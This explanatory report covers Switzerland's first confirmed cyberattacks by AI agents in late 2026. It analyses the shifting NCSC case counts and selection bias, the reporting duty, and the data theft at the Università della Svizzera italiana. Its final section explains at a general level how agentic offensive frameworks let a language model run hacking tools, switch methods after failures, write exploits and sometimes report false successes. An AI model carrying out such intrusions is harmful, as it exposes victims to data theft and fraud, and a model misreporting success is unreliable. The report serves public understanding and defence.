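# Switzerland's first confirmed cyberattacks with AI agents, November 2026

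## What did Switzerland announce, and what does a reader need to know to follow it?

On 24 November 2026 Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed the country's first cyberattacks using AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out with software tools. Its notice, *Cyberattacks involving AI agents*, said the victims were in at least two sectors but not how many there were. The NCSC's director, Florian Schütz, gave figures later that week in an interview with the public broadcaster SRF, summarised in Constantin (2026), *Switzerland confirms first AI agent cyberattacks on critical infrastructure*. He said there were five confirmed cases, and the attackers got into the victim's systems in four. Three of the five targets were operators of critical infrastructure, and two of those three attacks succeeded. The NCSC also advised companies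 to install critical security updates on systems reachable from the internet within 24 hours of their release.

Netzwoche's *KI-Agenten greifen zehn Schweizer Institutionen an* (2026) put the count at ten institutions on 2 December, and Inside IT's *KI-Agenten attackieren kritische Schweizer Infrastruktur* (2026) put it at twelve reports on 7 December. These numbers are small for a national warning, but the agents' speed alarmed the NCSC. The agents try easily guessed passwords and known weaknesses, as human intruders always have, but they often need only a fraction of the time. The NCSC had been more tentative in the spring, when its assessment *Use of AI in vulnerability management* (2026), last modified on 1 May, still described the scale of autonomous AI attacks as unclear.

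### Agents, chatbots and scanners

A chatbot takes a message and returns text. Someone who asks it how to check a server for outdated software gets a description of the steps, but then has to type the commands, read the output and work out what to try next. An AI agent does those things itself. The language model picks an action, a software tool carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which picks the next action. This repeats until the task is finished or somebody stops the program. *Agents on the brink*, by the telecoms company Swisscom, describes a general-purpose example called OpenClaw, an open-source assistant from January 2026 that can run commands on its user's computer, go online, install software and send messages.

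Automated tools were in use in this field long before AI agents. A vulnerability scanner, for example, sends a fixed list of probes to many addresses and records which responses suggest a known weakness. It is fast, but it can't go beyond its list, so if it finds a login page, it only records that the page exists. An agent that finds the same page can try a default password and, if that fails, identify the software the page runs on and look for a known weakness in it. The NCSC singled out this switching between known methods as one reason victims have less time to react. The distinction isn't sharp, since people have long written scripts that chain several steps together, but whoever writes a script has to foresee every branch. The NCSC calls software that equips agents for this work an "agentic offensive framework". Security specialists use the same software to test networks with the owner's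 permission.

### Flaws, patches and break-ins

A dental practice that takes bookings through a form on its website has an internet-facing system, meaning one that anyone on the internet can reach. If a programming mistake in the booking software lets a stranger open the patient records, that mistake is a vulnerability, or flaw. If attackers can use the flaw before any correction exists, it is a zero-day, and the practice can do little except take the form offline or restrict who can reach it. Once the software's maker releases a correction, called a patch, the flaw is no longer a zero-day, but the practice remains open to attack until somebody installs the patch. It may even be in more danger than before, because attackers can read the maker's announcement too. If an intruder gets into the patient records, that is a compromise, even if the intruder copies nothing and nobody at the practice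 notices.

"Vulnerability" has a narrow sense and a broad one. In the narrow sense, it means a software bug, which a patch can remove. The broad sense also includes wrong settings and weak passwords such as "admin", which a patch can't fix. The NCSC's November notice uses the narrow sense, listing guessable passwords separately from "known vulnerabilities". Swiss law defines the term more loosely, as a threat that stems from weaknesses or errors in IT resources. Schütz told SRF that an agent cannot enter a system without a vulnerability, and the meaning of that claim depends on which sense he intended.

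The NCSC's *Hot topics* records several examples from the autumn of 2026. On 21 October the office urged operators to fix two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, that let attackers run their own code on a server without logging in. On 17 November it told them to prepare for eleven patches to Java, another widespread programming language. A day later, six days before the notice about AI agents, it warned of a critical Java flaw nicknamed Java4Shell, for which updates were already available. The NCSC has not disclosed which flaws the agents exploited, as YAC News' *Switzerland confirms first AI-agent attacks, with four of five breaching systems* (2026) pointed out, so the timing does not establish a link between Java4Shell and the attacks.

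### The NCSC and its director

The office is called the Bundesamt für Cybersicherheit (BACS) in German, the OFCS in French and the UFCS in Italian. It kept "National Cyber Security Centre" as its English name when it became a federal office in January 2024, though some English-language pages of the Swiss government translate the German title as "Federal Office for Cybersecurity". It is separate from the British body of the same name, the UK NCSC.

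The Swiss NCSC belongs to the Federal Department of Defence, Civil Protection and Sport. It is the first point of contact on cybersecurity for businesses, public bodies, educational institutions and the general public, and it coordinates the national cyberstrategy. The *Verordnung über die Cybersicherheit* (2025), the cybersecurity ordinance of the Swiss government (the Bundesrat, or Federal Council), sets out its more technical duties. The office runs a national emergency team that analyses incidents and helps victims respond. When it learns of a flaw in a product, it gives the manufacturer 90 days to fix it, or less if attackers are already using the flaw. If more victims ask for help than it can handle, it may decide whom to help first and how much, taking into account public safety and the functioning of the economy.

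The NCSC leaves the prosecution of attackers to other authorities. Employees who find signs of a crime in a report may take them only to the director, who can file a criminal complaint if the offence seems serious enough. The NCSC may publish information about an incident if this helps to protect others, but it may not identify the victim without the victim's consent. This is why Schütz gave figures in the November announcement but did not name the victims.

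In October 2026, before the first Swiss cases came in, Schütz attended a meeting of cybersecurity officials in Dublin that focused on AI in cybersecurity, and another in Singapore that covered the security of autonomous AI systems, among other topics. In the annual report that the NCSC (2026) published in February, he had welcomed a decision by Parliament that would let the office make up for "existing underfunding" and carry out its new legal tasks, above all those under the duty to report cyberattacks.

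### Who counts as critical infrastructure

The term "critical infrastructure" and the duty to report cyberattacks on it both come from the Information Security Act (*Bundesgesetz über die Informationssicherheit*, 2020), passed by the Bundesversammlung, the Swiss parliament. Article 5 defines critical infrastructure as the supply of drinking water and energy, the infrastructure for information, communication and transport, and any other processes, systems and facilities essential to the economy or the well-being of the population. *Critical infrastructure cyberattacks must be reported* (2025), published on kmu.admin.ch, the federal portal for small businesses, groups these into nine sectors: energy, transport, food supply, healthcare, finance, waste management, information and communication, public security, and the public authorities.

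A definition that ends in "other processes, systems and facilities" is too open to base a legal duty on, so the Bundesversammlung listed 21 categories in Article 74b. The list extends well beyond dams and power stations to banks, insurers, hospitals on the cantonal hospital lists, railways, airports, news agencies of national importance, shipping companies on the Rhine and the national broadcasting corporation, which includes SRF.

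The list includes federal and communal authorities, as well as authorities of any size in the cantons, the 26 member states of the Swiss federation. It also includes universities, but the Bundesrat exempted those with fewer than 2,000 students. Providers of cloud computing, data centres, search engines and digital security services fall under the duty if they have a seat in Switzerland and do at least some of this work for paying customers, so a company that runs a data centre only for its own use is exempt. Makers of hardware or software that critical infrastructure uses can also fall under it, for instance if their product allows remote maintenance. A firm that only looks after its clients' office computers does not obviously fit any category. The term "critical infrastructure" therefore covers more than utilities such as the power grid, and the twelve reports that Inside IT described as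 attacks on critical infrastructure include attacks on cantonal authorities, an IT provider and an educational institution.

### The duty to report

Since 1 April 2025 the organisations on this list have had to report certain cyberattacks to the NCSC within 24 hours of discovering them. Under Article 74d and the thresholds in the ordinance, an attack is reportable if any one of these conditions holds:

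- It endangers the operation of the infrastructure. System failures that affect staff or outsiders are enough, and so is having to fall back on emergency plans to keep working.
- Information has leaked or somebody has tampered with it. It suffices that an unauthorised person has seen business-relevant information.
- It went undetected for a long time, which the Bundesrat set at more than 90 days.
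- It involves blackmail, threats or coercion against the organisation or the people who work for it.

The report must cover the type of attack, how and when it unfolded, its effects, any countermeasures and what the organisation knows about the attacker. Organisations file the report through the office's Cyber Security Hub and then have 14 days to complete it, according to the NCSC's *Reporting obligation*. Neither the Act nor the ordinance makes AI use a condition for reporting or a separate item in the report.

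Article 5 of the Act defines a "cyberattack" as a deliberate incident that impairs the confidentiality, availability or integrity of information, or the ability to trace how it was processed. An attempt that fails at the login page impairs none of these, so on a plain reading the operator does not have to report it. Statistics based on mandatory reports will therefore over-represent successful attacks.

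Failing to report a cyberattack on critical infrastructure can lead to a fine, but only after two warnings. According to *Failure to report cyberattacks on critical infrastructure*, by the law firm CMS, fines of up to 100,000 Swiss francs have been possible since 1 October 2025. They fall on the responsible individuals, who may be board members, managers or employees. The NCSC must first point out the suspected breach and set a deadline. If that passes without result, it issues a formal order with another deadline and an explicit threat of a fine. It files a complaint with the cantonal prosecutors only if this also fails. Mere negligence is not punishable. If the fine would not exceed 20,000 francs, the prosecutors may impose it on the company instead of looking for the person at fault.

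Everyone else can report voluntarily, and can do so anonymously. Voluntary reports have no deadline or threshold and can cover threats as well as incidents. Constantin wrote that the small and medium-sized companies among the first Swiss victims reported voluntarily.

The office received 200 mandatory reports and 27,128 voluntary ones in the first half of 2026, according to the NCSC's *Semi-Annual Report 2026/1* (2026). Fraud, particularly telephone scams, dominates the statistics, so the voluntary total is a poor measure of break-ins. The mandatory reports are a better baseline for November. Critical infrastructure operators were already reporting slightly more than one serious attack a day before anyone in Switzerland had confirmed a case with an AI agent. Three such cases among operators within a few days add little to that total.

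### Two limits of 24 hours

The reporting duty and the patching advice both set a limit of 24 hours, so they are easy to confuse. The law requires only the organisations on the list to report an attack within 24 hours of discovering it. The patching advice is a recommendation to all companies in Switzerland to install critical updates for internet-facing systems within 24 hours of their release.

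Suppose a hospital on a cantonal list uses the same booking software as the dental practice. The patch comes out at nine on Tuesday morning, so the NCSC's advice is to install it by nine on Wednesday. The hospital misses that deadline, and an intruder reads patient records on Thursday night. The IT staff discover this at eight on Saturday morning, so the hospital has until eight on Sunday morning to report the attack. The advice to patch by Wednesday also applies to the dental practice, but the practice is not on the list and does not have to report an attack to the NCSC, although data-protection law may require it to notify the federal data protection commissioner.

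## How many attacks were there, and how many succeeded?

Between 24 November and 7 December 2026, the NCSC gave four counts of attacks with AI agents, one in its written notice and three through the media. The number of cases rose each time, but the number of successful attacks fell from four to three and then returned to four.

| Date | Source | Cases | Successes | What the NCSC was counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
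| 24 November | NCSC notice | no number | every case | Attacks on companies and on infrastructure operators in at least two sectors |
| By 26 November | Schütz to SRF, in Constantin | 5 | 4 | Attacks on three infrastructure operators, plus small and medium-sized companies that reported voluntarily |
| 2 December | NCSC to SRF, in Netzwoche | 10 | 3 | Attacks on "institutions" in four sectors |
| 7 December | NCSC spokeswoman to the news agency Keystone-SDA, in Inside IT | 12 | 4 of the 11 described | Reports of attacks on critical infrastructure, one of them by paid researchers |

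### From every attack to four out of five

In its notice of 24 November, the NCSC wrote that all the attacks it knew of had led to a compromise. The German original, BACS's *Cyberangriffe mit KI-Agenten*, contains the same statement, so the English version was not a mistranslation. By the next morning, the headline of Inside IT's *Cyberangriffe mit KI* (2026) gave a "100%" success rate. Within two days, however, Schütz told SRF that there had been five cases, four of them successful.

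Constantin noticed the mismatch and added that SRF had not explained it. The simplest explanation is that the notice was correct when it came out and a fifth report, about a failed attack, arrived later. Schütz said that all five reports had come in within recent days, so the timing is plausible. But the NCSC may already have had all five on Tuesday and changed its assessment of one by Thursday, in which case the notice was wrong from the start. The NCSC has not said which happened.

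Schütz's figures also imply that the attackers got into both of the small companies that reported voluntarily, since four attacks succeeded overall and only two of those were against the three infrastructure operators. This is not very surprising, because a small company that has kept an intruder out has little reason to tell a federal office about it.

The date of Schütz's interview is uncertain. Constantin dates it to Thursday, 26 November, and The News International's *Switzerland reports five cyberattacks involving AI agents* (2026) also attributes the figures to the agency "on Thursday". However, Cedar News' *Fünf bestätigte Fälle* (2026), a short digest under SRF's headline, is time-stamped 7:15 that morning, Swiss time. The figures were therefore public by then, and Schütz may well have given the interview on Wednesday.

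The News International, crediting SRF, listed electricity, water and telecommunications providers among the affected sectors. In Constantin's summary of the same SRF report, these are only examples of what "critical infrastructure" means in Switzerland. Constantin's version is more likely to be right, because neither of the NCSC's December breakdowns includes an electricity, water or telecoms company.

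### Ten institutions, then twelve reports

Six of the ten institutions in the 2 December count were cantonal authorities, and the attackers got into one of them. They also got into an IT service provider and an educational institution, but failed at two financial companies. ICTjournal's *Cyberattaques par agents IA* (2026) gives the same figures in French, but it does not count as a second confirmation because it adapts the Netzwoche article and both credit SRF.

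On Monday, 7 December, the total stood at twelve. An NCSC spokeswoman gave details to Keystone-SDA that day, after *NZZ am Sonntag* had taken up the story. Her breakdown, as published by Inside IT, lists the same ten cases and outcomes as on 2 December, plus a successful attack in the postal sector. That makes eleven cases, four of them successful. The sector and outcome of the twelfth have not been published.

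The postal case was part of a bug bounty programme, in which an organisation invites outside researchers to look for flaws and pays them for what they find. The researchers got in and were paid. This is evidence that an AI agent can get into a system in that sector, but the organisation had invited the attempt. The rise from ten to twelve reports therefore includes at most one additional hostile attack. The twelve reports also do not represent twelve crimes, although headlines about attacks on Swiss infrastructure can give that impression.

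### Why successes could fall while cases doubled

If four attacks had succeeded by 26 November, at least four had succeeded by 2 December, so new attacks can't explain the lower figure. The NCSC must have changed what it was counting or reassessed a case, unless somebody passed on a figure wrongly.

The most likely explanation is that the office changed which organizations it counted. In November it counted both infrastructure operators and small companies, but the December figures seem to cover only infrastructure operators. Without the two small companies, the November count is three cases, two of them successful. Cases then rise from three to ten to twelve, and successes from two to three to four.

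This is an inference that neither the NCSC nor any of the outlets has confirmed. The best evidence is that Inside IT explicitly says the twelve reports concern critical infrastructure. Netzwoche's article refers only to "institutions", but its ten cases match ten of the eleven that the spokeswoman described later. The NCSC also tends to separate the two groups. NCSC's *Cyberthreat level remains high* (2026) explains that the semi-annual report of March 2026 was the first to present reportable attacks on critical infrastructure alongside the voluntary reports. According to Inside IT's *Cyber-Meldepflicht beschert dem Bacs Mehrarbeit* (2026), voluntary reports fell by about 6% between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while reports of attacks on critical infrastructure rose.

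The NCSC may instead have dropped one of the November cases after concluding that no AI agent was involved. It may also have narrowed its definition of a successful attack, for example by no longer counting an intruder who got in but took nothing. The December count may not have been limited to infrastructure operators, because the IT service provider on the list could be one of the small companies from November and may have reported voluntarily.

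If the change of scope is the right explanation, seven new infrastructure cases reached the NCSC within about a week, and only one of those attacks succeeded. Adding back the two small companies would bring the total on 2 December to twelve cases and five successes, raising the success rate from the published 30% to 42%. By 7 December, the combined total would be fourteen reports and at least six successes, including the paid one. The NCSC has not published a combined total.

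### How much five or ten cases can tell

Even with a consistent scope, these numbers are very small. A standard way to express the uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval, which for a success rate is roughly the range of underlying rates that could plausibly have produced the observed result. Calculating one requires assuming that the reported cases are a random sample of all AI-agent attacks on Swiss organisations. They aren't, but the interval shows how uncertain the success rate would be even if they were.

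The exact 95% interval for the success rate, based on Schütz's four successes out of five, runs from about 28% to 99%. If the true success rate is *p*, the probability of at least four successes in five attacks is 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵. This is about 2.5% at *p* = 28%, so a lower true rate would make the observed result very surprising. A true rate above about 99% would make even one failure very surprising. For three successes out of ten, the same method gives an interval of about 7% to 65%.

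The two intervals overlap between 28% and 65%, so a constant success rate of 45%, for example, would be compatible with both counts. Chance alone could explain the apparent drop from 80% to 30%, without better defences or weaker attackers. The notice of 24 November has no interval because the NCSC did not publish the number of cases. If there were four, the lower limit would be about 40%.

The figures for subgroups are even less informative. One success in six attacks on cantonal authorities is compatible with an underlying success rate anywhere from under 1% to 64%, and two successes in three attacks on infrastructure operators with a rate from 9% to 99%. These figures don't show that cantonal authorities have better defences than infrastructure operators.

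The intervals also assume that the cases are independent, which is doubtful for the cantonal authorities. If one attacker used the same agent against the same kind of web portal in six cantons, we would learn little more from the six results than from one or two. The NCSC has not said whether the six attacks had a common origin. If they did, the intervals understate the uncertainty.

### The attacks that nobody reports

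More cases would narrow the intervals but would not solve the larger problem, which is that the NCSC is more likely to learn of an attack if it succeeds. Someone at the organisation has to notice the attack, someone has to find signs of an AI agent, and someone has to decide to report it. An organisation that discovers an intruder in its files will investigate, and may call in specialists to examine the system logs. A failed attempt may leave only a few rejected logins among many others from ordinary automated tools.

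In an invented example, AI agents attack 400 Swiss organisations and get into 20, a success rate of 5%. Four of the 20 victims report the attack, as does one of the 380 organisations that kept the agents out. The NCSC then has five reports and four successes, the figures Schütz gave, and the apparent success rate is 80%. If six more of the 380 had reported the failed attacks on them, the apparent rate would have been 36%, even though the agents had done nothing different.

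If every count in the first version were a hundred times larger, the NCSC would have 500 reports with 400 successes, and the 95% interval would shrink to roughly 76% to 83%. The true rate of 5% would still be far outside that interval, because a larger sample reduces error from chance but not from selection.

The size of the selection effect depends on how much more likely a breached organisation is to report an attack than one that kept the attacker out. If that ratio is *k*, the odds of success among all attacks are the odds among reported attacks divided by *k*. Nobody knows the real value of *k* for these cases, so the examples here use 20 only as an illustration. With four reported successes to one failure, the odds among all attacks would be 4 to 20, a success rate of about 17%. With three reported successes to seven failures, the rate would be about 2%.

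The value of *k* also probably changed between November and December. After 24 November, organisations that had never thought about AI agents had a reason to check their logs for them. The NCSC was also sharing technical indicators with infrastructure operators to help them detect such attacks. Both would help organisations find more failed attempts, particularly infrastructure operators, and the December counts do include seven failures, compared with the one Schütz had reported. Better defences or a shift to harder targets could also explain the increase. The published figures aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

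The five cantonal authorities and two financial companies that kept the attackers out probably didn't have to report the attacks, so they may have done so voluntarily. According to NCSC's *Current figures*, the office's general statistics include incidents that the reporter detected early and that caused no damage. But whether an organisation voluntarily reports a failed attack depends on how conscientious it is and how much time its staff can spare.

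Successful attacks can also go uncounted. A quiet intruder may stay unnoticed for months, so some successes from November may be missing from the December counts. A company may also hide a break-in out of embarrassment, or an organisation may report one without knowing that an AI agent was behind it. Inside IT's *Meldungen von Cybervorfällen beim Bund erreichen Rekordhoch* (2026) put the number of voluntary reports in a single week at 1,587, the highest since at least early 2025. A few of these could easily be unrecognised AI-agent attacks. Still, failed attempts probably far outnumber hidden successes, since an agent can try many systems with little effort and most of what it tries will not work. On balance, the reported success rates are more likely to be too high than too low.

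The success rate also depends on what counts as one attack. An agent might check a thousand websites for a particular weakness, find it on three and break into two of those. The success rate is two in three if only attempts to exploit the weakness count as attacks, but two in a thousand if every check counts. The NCSC has not published a definition for its counts.

### What the percentages mean

The "100%" figure of 24 November is based on the reports that the NCSC had received by that day. It shows that AI agents had got into real Swiss systems, which is important, but it does not mean that every attack by an agent will succeed. By 2 December the NCSC knew of seven organisations where such attacks had failed.

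The "80%" is the share of successes in a group of five that included two companies with no duty to report. The "30%" is the share of successes in a group of ten that probably consisted only of infrastructure operators. Neither figure is the probability that an agent will get into a given company, and the difference between them does not show a trend.

The figures also don't show whether AI agents succeed more often than human attackers. In its notice, the NCSC predicted more frequent, faster and automated attacks "with a correspondingly higher success rate". That may prove correct, but the office has published no success rate for attacks without agents to compare with, and its existing reports would have the same bias towards successful attacks. A fair comparison would need a fixed group of organisations that record every attempt against their systems, including failed ones, and can tell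 which came from an agent.

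## Who was attacked, and what harm was done?

Two of the successful attacks that Schütz counted in November hit operators of critical infrastructure. In its notice, the NCSC wrote that the attacks had affected at least two sectors. Constantin reported that Schütz told SRF there had been no major outages. The NCSC has withheld the two operators' names and sectors, how the attackers got in, and what they reached. It also declined to discuss individual incidents with Corriere del Ticino, a daily newspaper in the canton of Ticino, so the newspaper's *Per la prima volta ciberattacchi alle infrastrutture critiche* (2026) could not report which cantons the victims were in.

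The December figures probably include the infrastructure cases from November. If so, the two operators are among the three organisations that attackers had got into by 2 December: a cantonal authority, an IT service provider and an educational institution. If the IT provider was one of the small companies from November, the two operators are the cantonal authority and the educational institution.

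The attacks may have done serious harm even though they caused no major outages, because an intruder can copy every file on a server without interrupting anyone's work. The law requires operators to report a data leak even if nothing else happens. If the two operators reported the attacks because they had to, somebody most likely read or altered their data, although a short system failure or a blackmail attempt would also have required a report.

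The break-in at the IT provider could do the most damage to others. IT providers often hold administrator passwords for their clients' systems, and an intruder who finds them can use them to break into those systems. The NCSC has not said whether this happened.

### Why the NCSC names no victims

In December the NCSC would not say which cantonal authority the attackers had got into. According to Inside IT, it treats reports as confidential. Schütz also declined to identify victims in November, leaving them to speak for themselves. By law, the office may not identify a victim without its consent. The rule also makes practical sense, because the NCSC depends on organisations reporting attacks and most have no duty to do so. A small company that expected to be named in the news would be less likely to report a break-in, and the office would then have less information to warn others with.

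Besides the victims' names, the NCSC has not disclosed which software the attackers exploited. Doing so would let other users of that software check their own systems, and in most cases would not identify the victim. The NCSC may not know the entry point in every case, and it may have passed some of this information to infrastructure operators, with whom it shares technical indicators. But a small company outside that group has learned only that the agents use weak passwords and known flaws.

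Victims may speak publicly about an attack, but an operator that loses only internal documents can stay silent. Victims that lose personal data may have to warn the people affected, which makes the attack hard to keep secret. The cases that become public will therefore tend to involve personal data, as the only one so far does.

### Were electricity, water and telecoms providers among the victims?

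The three victims were probably not an electricity company, a water company and a telecoms company. The News International reported that they were, but its report seems to rest on one ambiguous German sentence. Cedar News, which appears to reproduce SRF's wording, says the attacks affected three operators of critical infrastructure, then continues, "Dazu gehören beispielsweise Strom- und Wasserversorger oder Telekom-Anbieter" (roughly, "These include, for example, electricity and water suppliers or telecoms providers"). "These" could refer to the three operators or to critical infrastructure in general, but "for example" and "or" make sense only in the general reading. A journalist who knew that the victims were one company of each kind would have had no reason to write either. The NCSC was also refusing to name sectors that week, so SRF would have needed another source for them.

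### Office IT and operational technology

The harm from a confirmed break-in at a waterworks would depend on which computers the intruder reached. Office IT handles e-mail, invoices and customer records, while operational technology runs the pumps and valves. An intruder in the office network can steal customer data or encrypt the files and demand a ransom. One who controls the pumps may be able to cut off the water. *Cyberangriff* (2025), a risk dossier from the Federal Office for Civil Protection (BABS), defines cyberattacks by the harm they do to the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information, and adds that some types can also have physical effects.

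The two kinds of network are often connected, for instance so that the billing department can see meter readings. If the connection is poorly guarded, an intruder can use it to get from the office network to the plant network. A break-in that stays in the office network can also disrupt the physical service, because an operator that doesn't know how far the intruder has got may shut down the plant as a precaution.

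Nothing published shows that an AI agent reached operational technology in Switzerland. The NCSC wrote only that the attackers had compromised the victims' "IT systems". That wording does not quite rule out operational technology, since people often use "IT" for all of an organisation's computers. The absence of major outages does not rule it out either, since an intruder could look around a control network without stopping anything. The type of victim is better evidence that no agent reached it, because a university, an IT provider and a cantonal administration mainly process information, although a canton may also control such things as traffic lights.

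### The breach at the Università della Svizzera italiana

The Università della Svizzera italiana (USI) in Lugano is the only victim to have described its case publicly. On 19 November it announced that unauthorised people had accessed data in one of its applications. Corriere del Ticino's *L'USI vittima di un «incidente informatico»* (2026) quotes the statement at length. The attackers exploited a vulnerability in the software of an online form system, which the university used for surveys, scholarship requests and some types of job application. The server held the completed forms and any attached documents.

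A system like this is hard to protect because the university can't put the job application form behind a staff login, and the software must accept files from any applicant. At USI, the completed forms were also on the affected server, so an intruder who broke into the form software may not have needed a second step to reach them.

Accounts differ on how long the attackers had access. The university's statement gave the period as "between" 9 and 17 November, and laRegione's *Attacco hacker all'Università della Svizzera italiana* (2026) repeats that wording in its report of the statement. A day later, the university's operating director, Alan Valnegri, gave an interview to Corriere del Ticino. The resulting article, *L'attacco hacker all'USI?* (2026), dates the theft to 9 and 17 November, which suggests two separate intrusions. Both versions can be true if the attackers got in on the 9th and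 came back on the 17th. Either way, they could still get in eight days after they first did.

Valnegri said the university realised something was wrong because the attackers had left traces in the form system and disrupted the service. The university said it had ended the incident "immediately", which can only mean immediately after discovering it. If the form system had kept working normally, the university might have discovered the attack much later.

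A human intruder could also have copied the files in eight days, so the speed of AI agents, the NCSC's main worry, probably made little difference to the theft itself. Speed may have mattered earlier, if the agent found the flaw before the university had a chance to fix it. Valnegri described agents that continuously watch the network for vulnerabilities, and said that USI's monitoring systems had prevented any such breach until then.

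After learning of the attack, the university secured the server, informed the authorities and began working with outside specialists. It also notified about 8,000 people whose data the attackers may have taken. Netzwoche, following SRF, wrote that the attackers did take the data of around 8,000 users, and Valnegri's remark that the attacker had accessed all the files at the same time supports this. When USI made its announcement, however, it was still checking how large the breach was and how sensitive the data was.

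Valnegri told SRF that the greatest danger was now identity theft. Someone with the stolen data could submit applications in a victim's name to public authorities, banks or insurance companies. Job applications are well suited to this because they usually contain an address, a date of birth and a career history, and often copies of certificates. Unlike a stolen password, a date of birth can't be changed. Scholarship applicants may also have had to document their income.

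The university mostly warned those affected about suspicious messages. It advised them not to open unusual links or attachments, and not to give out passwords or personal information without verifying who is asking. If someone requests documents, bank details or a payment, they should check with the university through its official channels. These precautions help against fraudsters who use the stolen data to make a message convincing, for example by mentioning a job the recipient applied for. They do little against a fraudster who goes straight to a bank with the data, because the victim may hear nothing until the bank sends a bill. The main protection then is the bank's own identity check.

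The NCSC said in early December that it knew of no targeted attacks of this kind on individuals' e-banking. This does not rule out loan applications in stolen names, which are not attacks on e-banking and would not appear in the NCSC's count of AI-agent attacks.

### Is USI one of the NCSC's cases?

The attack on USI is probably one of the cases the NCSC reported, but the NCSC has not confirmed this. Its December figures include exactly one breached educational institution, and SRF described the USI attack in its report on those figures. The timing also fits. The attack ended a week before the NCSC wrote that it had received its first reports "in recent days", and Valnegri blamed AI agents on 20 November, four days before the NCSC confirmed any case. The university had informed the authorities by then, and the duty to report covers all but the smallest universities.

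None of this rules out a coincidence. AI agents may have got into a second educational institution that has not made the attack public, and the "competent authorities" that USI informed may not have included the NCSC. USI concluded from its system logs that an AI agent was involved, but the NCSC may have judged the evidence differently.

If USI belongs in the count, it is probably also one of the two infrastructure operators that Schütz mentioned in November. One of the two successful attacks on Swiss critical infrastructure would then have been a data theft from a university's online forms. This is serious for the people whose documents were on that server, but it is a different kind of harm from a power cut.

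### Who was behind the attacks?

Apart from the paid researchers in the postal case, the NCSC has not publicly linked anyone to the attacks. Valnegri doubts that investigators will ever find out who attacked USI. He expects the forensic trail to end at servers in places where anonymity is guaranteed, and named the Netherlands as an example. The country may matter less than how attackers use servers. They can rent a server under a false name or take over somebody else's, so its location reveals little about who gave the orders. The tools also reveal little about the attacker if anyone can download them.

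The NCSC would not comment on individual incidents, but it told Corriere del Ticino about possible motives for cyberattacks in general. It said most attacks are financially motivated. Attackers may steal data, or encrypt a victim's systems and demand money to restore them. They may also sell their access to other criminals.

The harm is harder to judge when criminals break in to sell access. They have good reason to leave the victim's systems running, and the buyer may not use the access until weeks later. As far as anyone knows, Schütz was right in late November that there had been no major outages. But if an intruder sold access before the victim shut the intruder out, the worst damage could still follow.

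The NCSC also said that, depending on the geopolitical situation, Switzerland could become a "proxy target" because of its close ties to Western states. A government or group in conflict with one of those states might attack Switzerland instead. Swiss organisations could also suffer collateral damage from attacks on other countries. The NCSC said the aim in such cases might be to gather information or disrupt operations. It offered no evidence that any of the attacks with AI agents was of this kind.

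The data stolen from USI would be most useful to fraudsters, which fits a financial motive, but a foreign intelligence service might also be interested in researchers' career histories. Investigators would learn more about the motive from what the thieves do with the data than from the theft itself.

The choice of victims may reveal even less about what the attackers wanted, because an agent may attack whatever it finds open. Valnegri contrasted earlier attackers, who had malicious intentions towards a particular institution, with agents that constantly search for any vulnerable system. That contrast is too sharp, because criminals could already search this way with ordinary scanners. Six of the ten attacks known by 2 December were on cantonal authorities, but that isn't enough to show a political campaign. Cantonal authorities run many public websites and have a duty to report attacks, so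 they could easily dominate the list even if the attackers had no interest in government.

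## What is an agentic offensive framework, and how much does it do by itself?

An agentic offensive framework is a program that connects a language model to hacking tools and lets the model decide how to use them. The attackers in the first Swiss cases used such software, according to the NCSC. The term was in use by 30 October, when it appeared in the full title of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026). A month later, the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued an alert, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), which defines the frameworks as software that uses agents to automate "stages" of an attack. A framework may therefore handle a whole break-in or only part of one.

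CISA and the FBI call the technology "super intelligence". *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) explains that an executive order by the Trump administration told agencies to use this term in place of "artificial intelligence". The term is not a judgement about how capable the tools are.

### The working cycle

A person starts by naming a target and typing a goal in ordinary language, such as obtaining a company's customer records. The framework sends this to the language model, along with standing instructions and a description of the tools the framework can run. The model drafts a plan and requests a first action, such as checking which of the company's systems respond to outside connections.

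A language model only produces text, so its request for an action does nothing until the framework carries it out. The framework runs the matching tool and returns the output to the model, which then requests the next action. The framework can also keep a record of addresses, software versions and passwords, because a password found later may open a system the agent gave up on earlier.

How much these agents do by themselves depends a lot on what they do after a failure. The FBI's public notice of 5 December, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), lists rapid changes to failed requests and the use of newly discovered credentials among their typical features.

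Being able to change methods can greatly improve an attacker's chance of breaking in. Suppose a break-in takes four steps in a row, and each method has a 30% chance of working. A program with one method per step gets through all four with probability 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%. An agent that can try five methods per step gets past each step with probability 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83.2%, and through all four with probability 0.832⁴, or about 48%.

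The calculation assumes that the methods fail independently, which overstates the attacker's chances, because one good defence can stop many methods at once. For example, the FBI's alert of 13 November, *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), describes agents already inside a network that tried four known ways of reaching its central servers, and security software blocked them.

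### What the language model adds

Attackers and testers already had scanners and collections of exploits, which are ready-made programs that each use a particular flaw. Somebody still had to read the scanner's report, pick a suitable exploit, adjust it to the target and, if it failed, work out why. In an agentic framework the model does this work, and the tools can stay the same. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) describes campaigns in which attackers' agents automated intrusions across several platforms with standard tools.

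The model's main advantage over a script is that it can interpret text in any form, such as an unfamiliar error message, an instruction manual or an e-mail in a stolen mailbox, and combine what it finds with the results of an earlier scan. It can also write code that a collection lacks. *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) describes a framework that wrote code to exploit flaws in real attacks. An attacker with such a framework does not have to wait for somebody else to publish an exploit, although there still has to be a flaw to exploit.

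The framework also reduces the expertise a user needs, because the user can state the goal in plain language. The FBI warned that ARTEX lets people with minimal technical skill run complex attacks on several targets at once. The security company CrowdStrike expects low-skilled hackers to become much more dangerous within a year (Geller, 2026, *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions*). Models also make mistakes that scanners don't, such as reporting a success that never happened, and an unskilled user is less likely to notice them.

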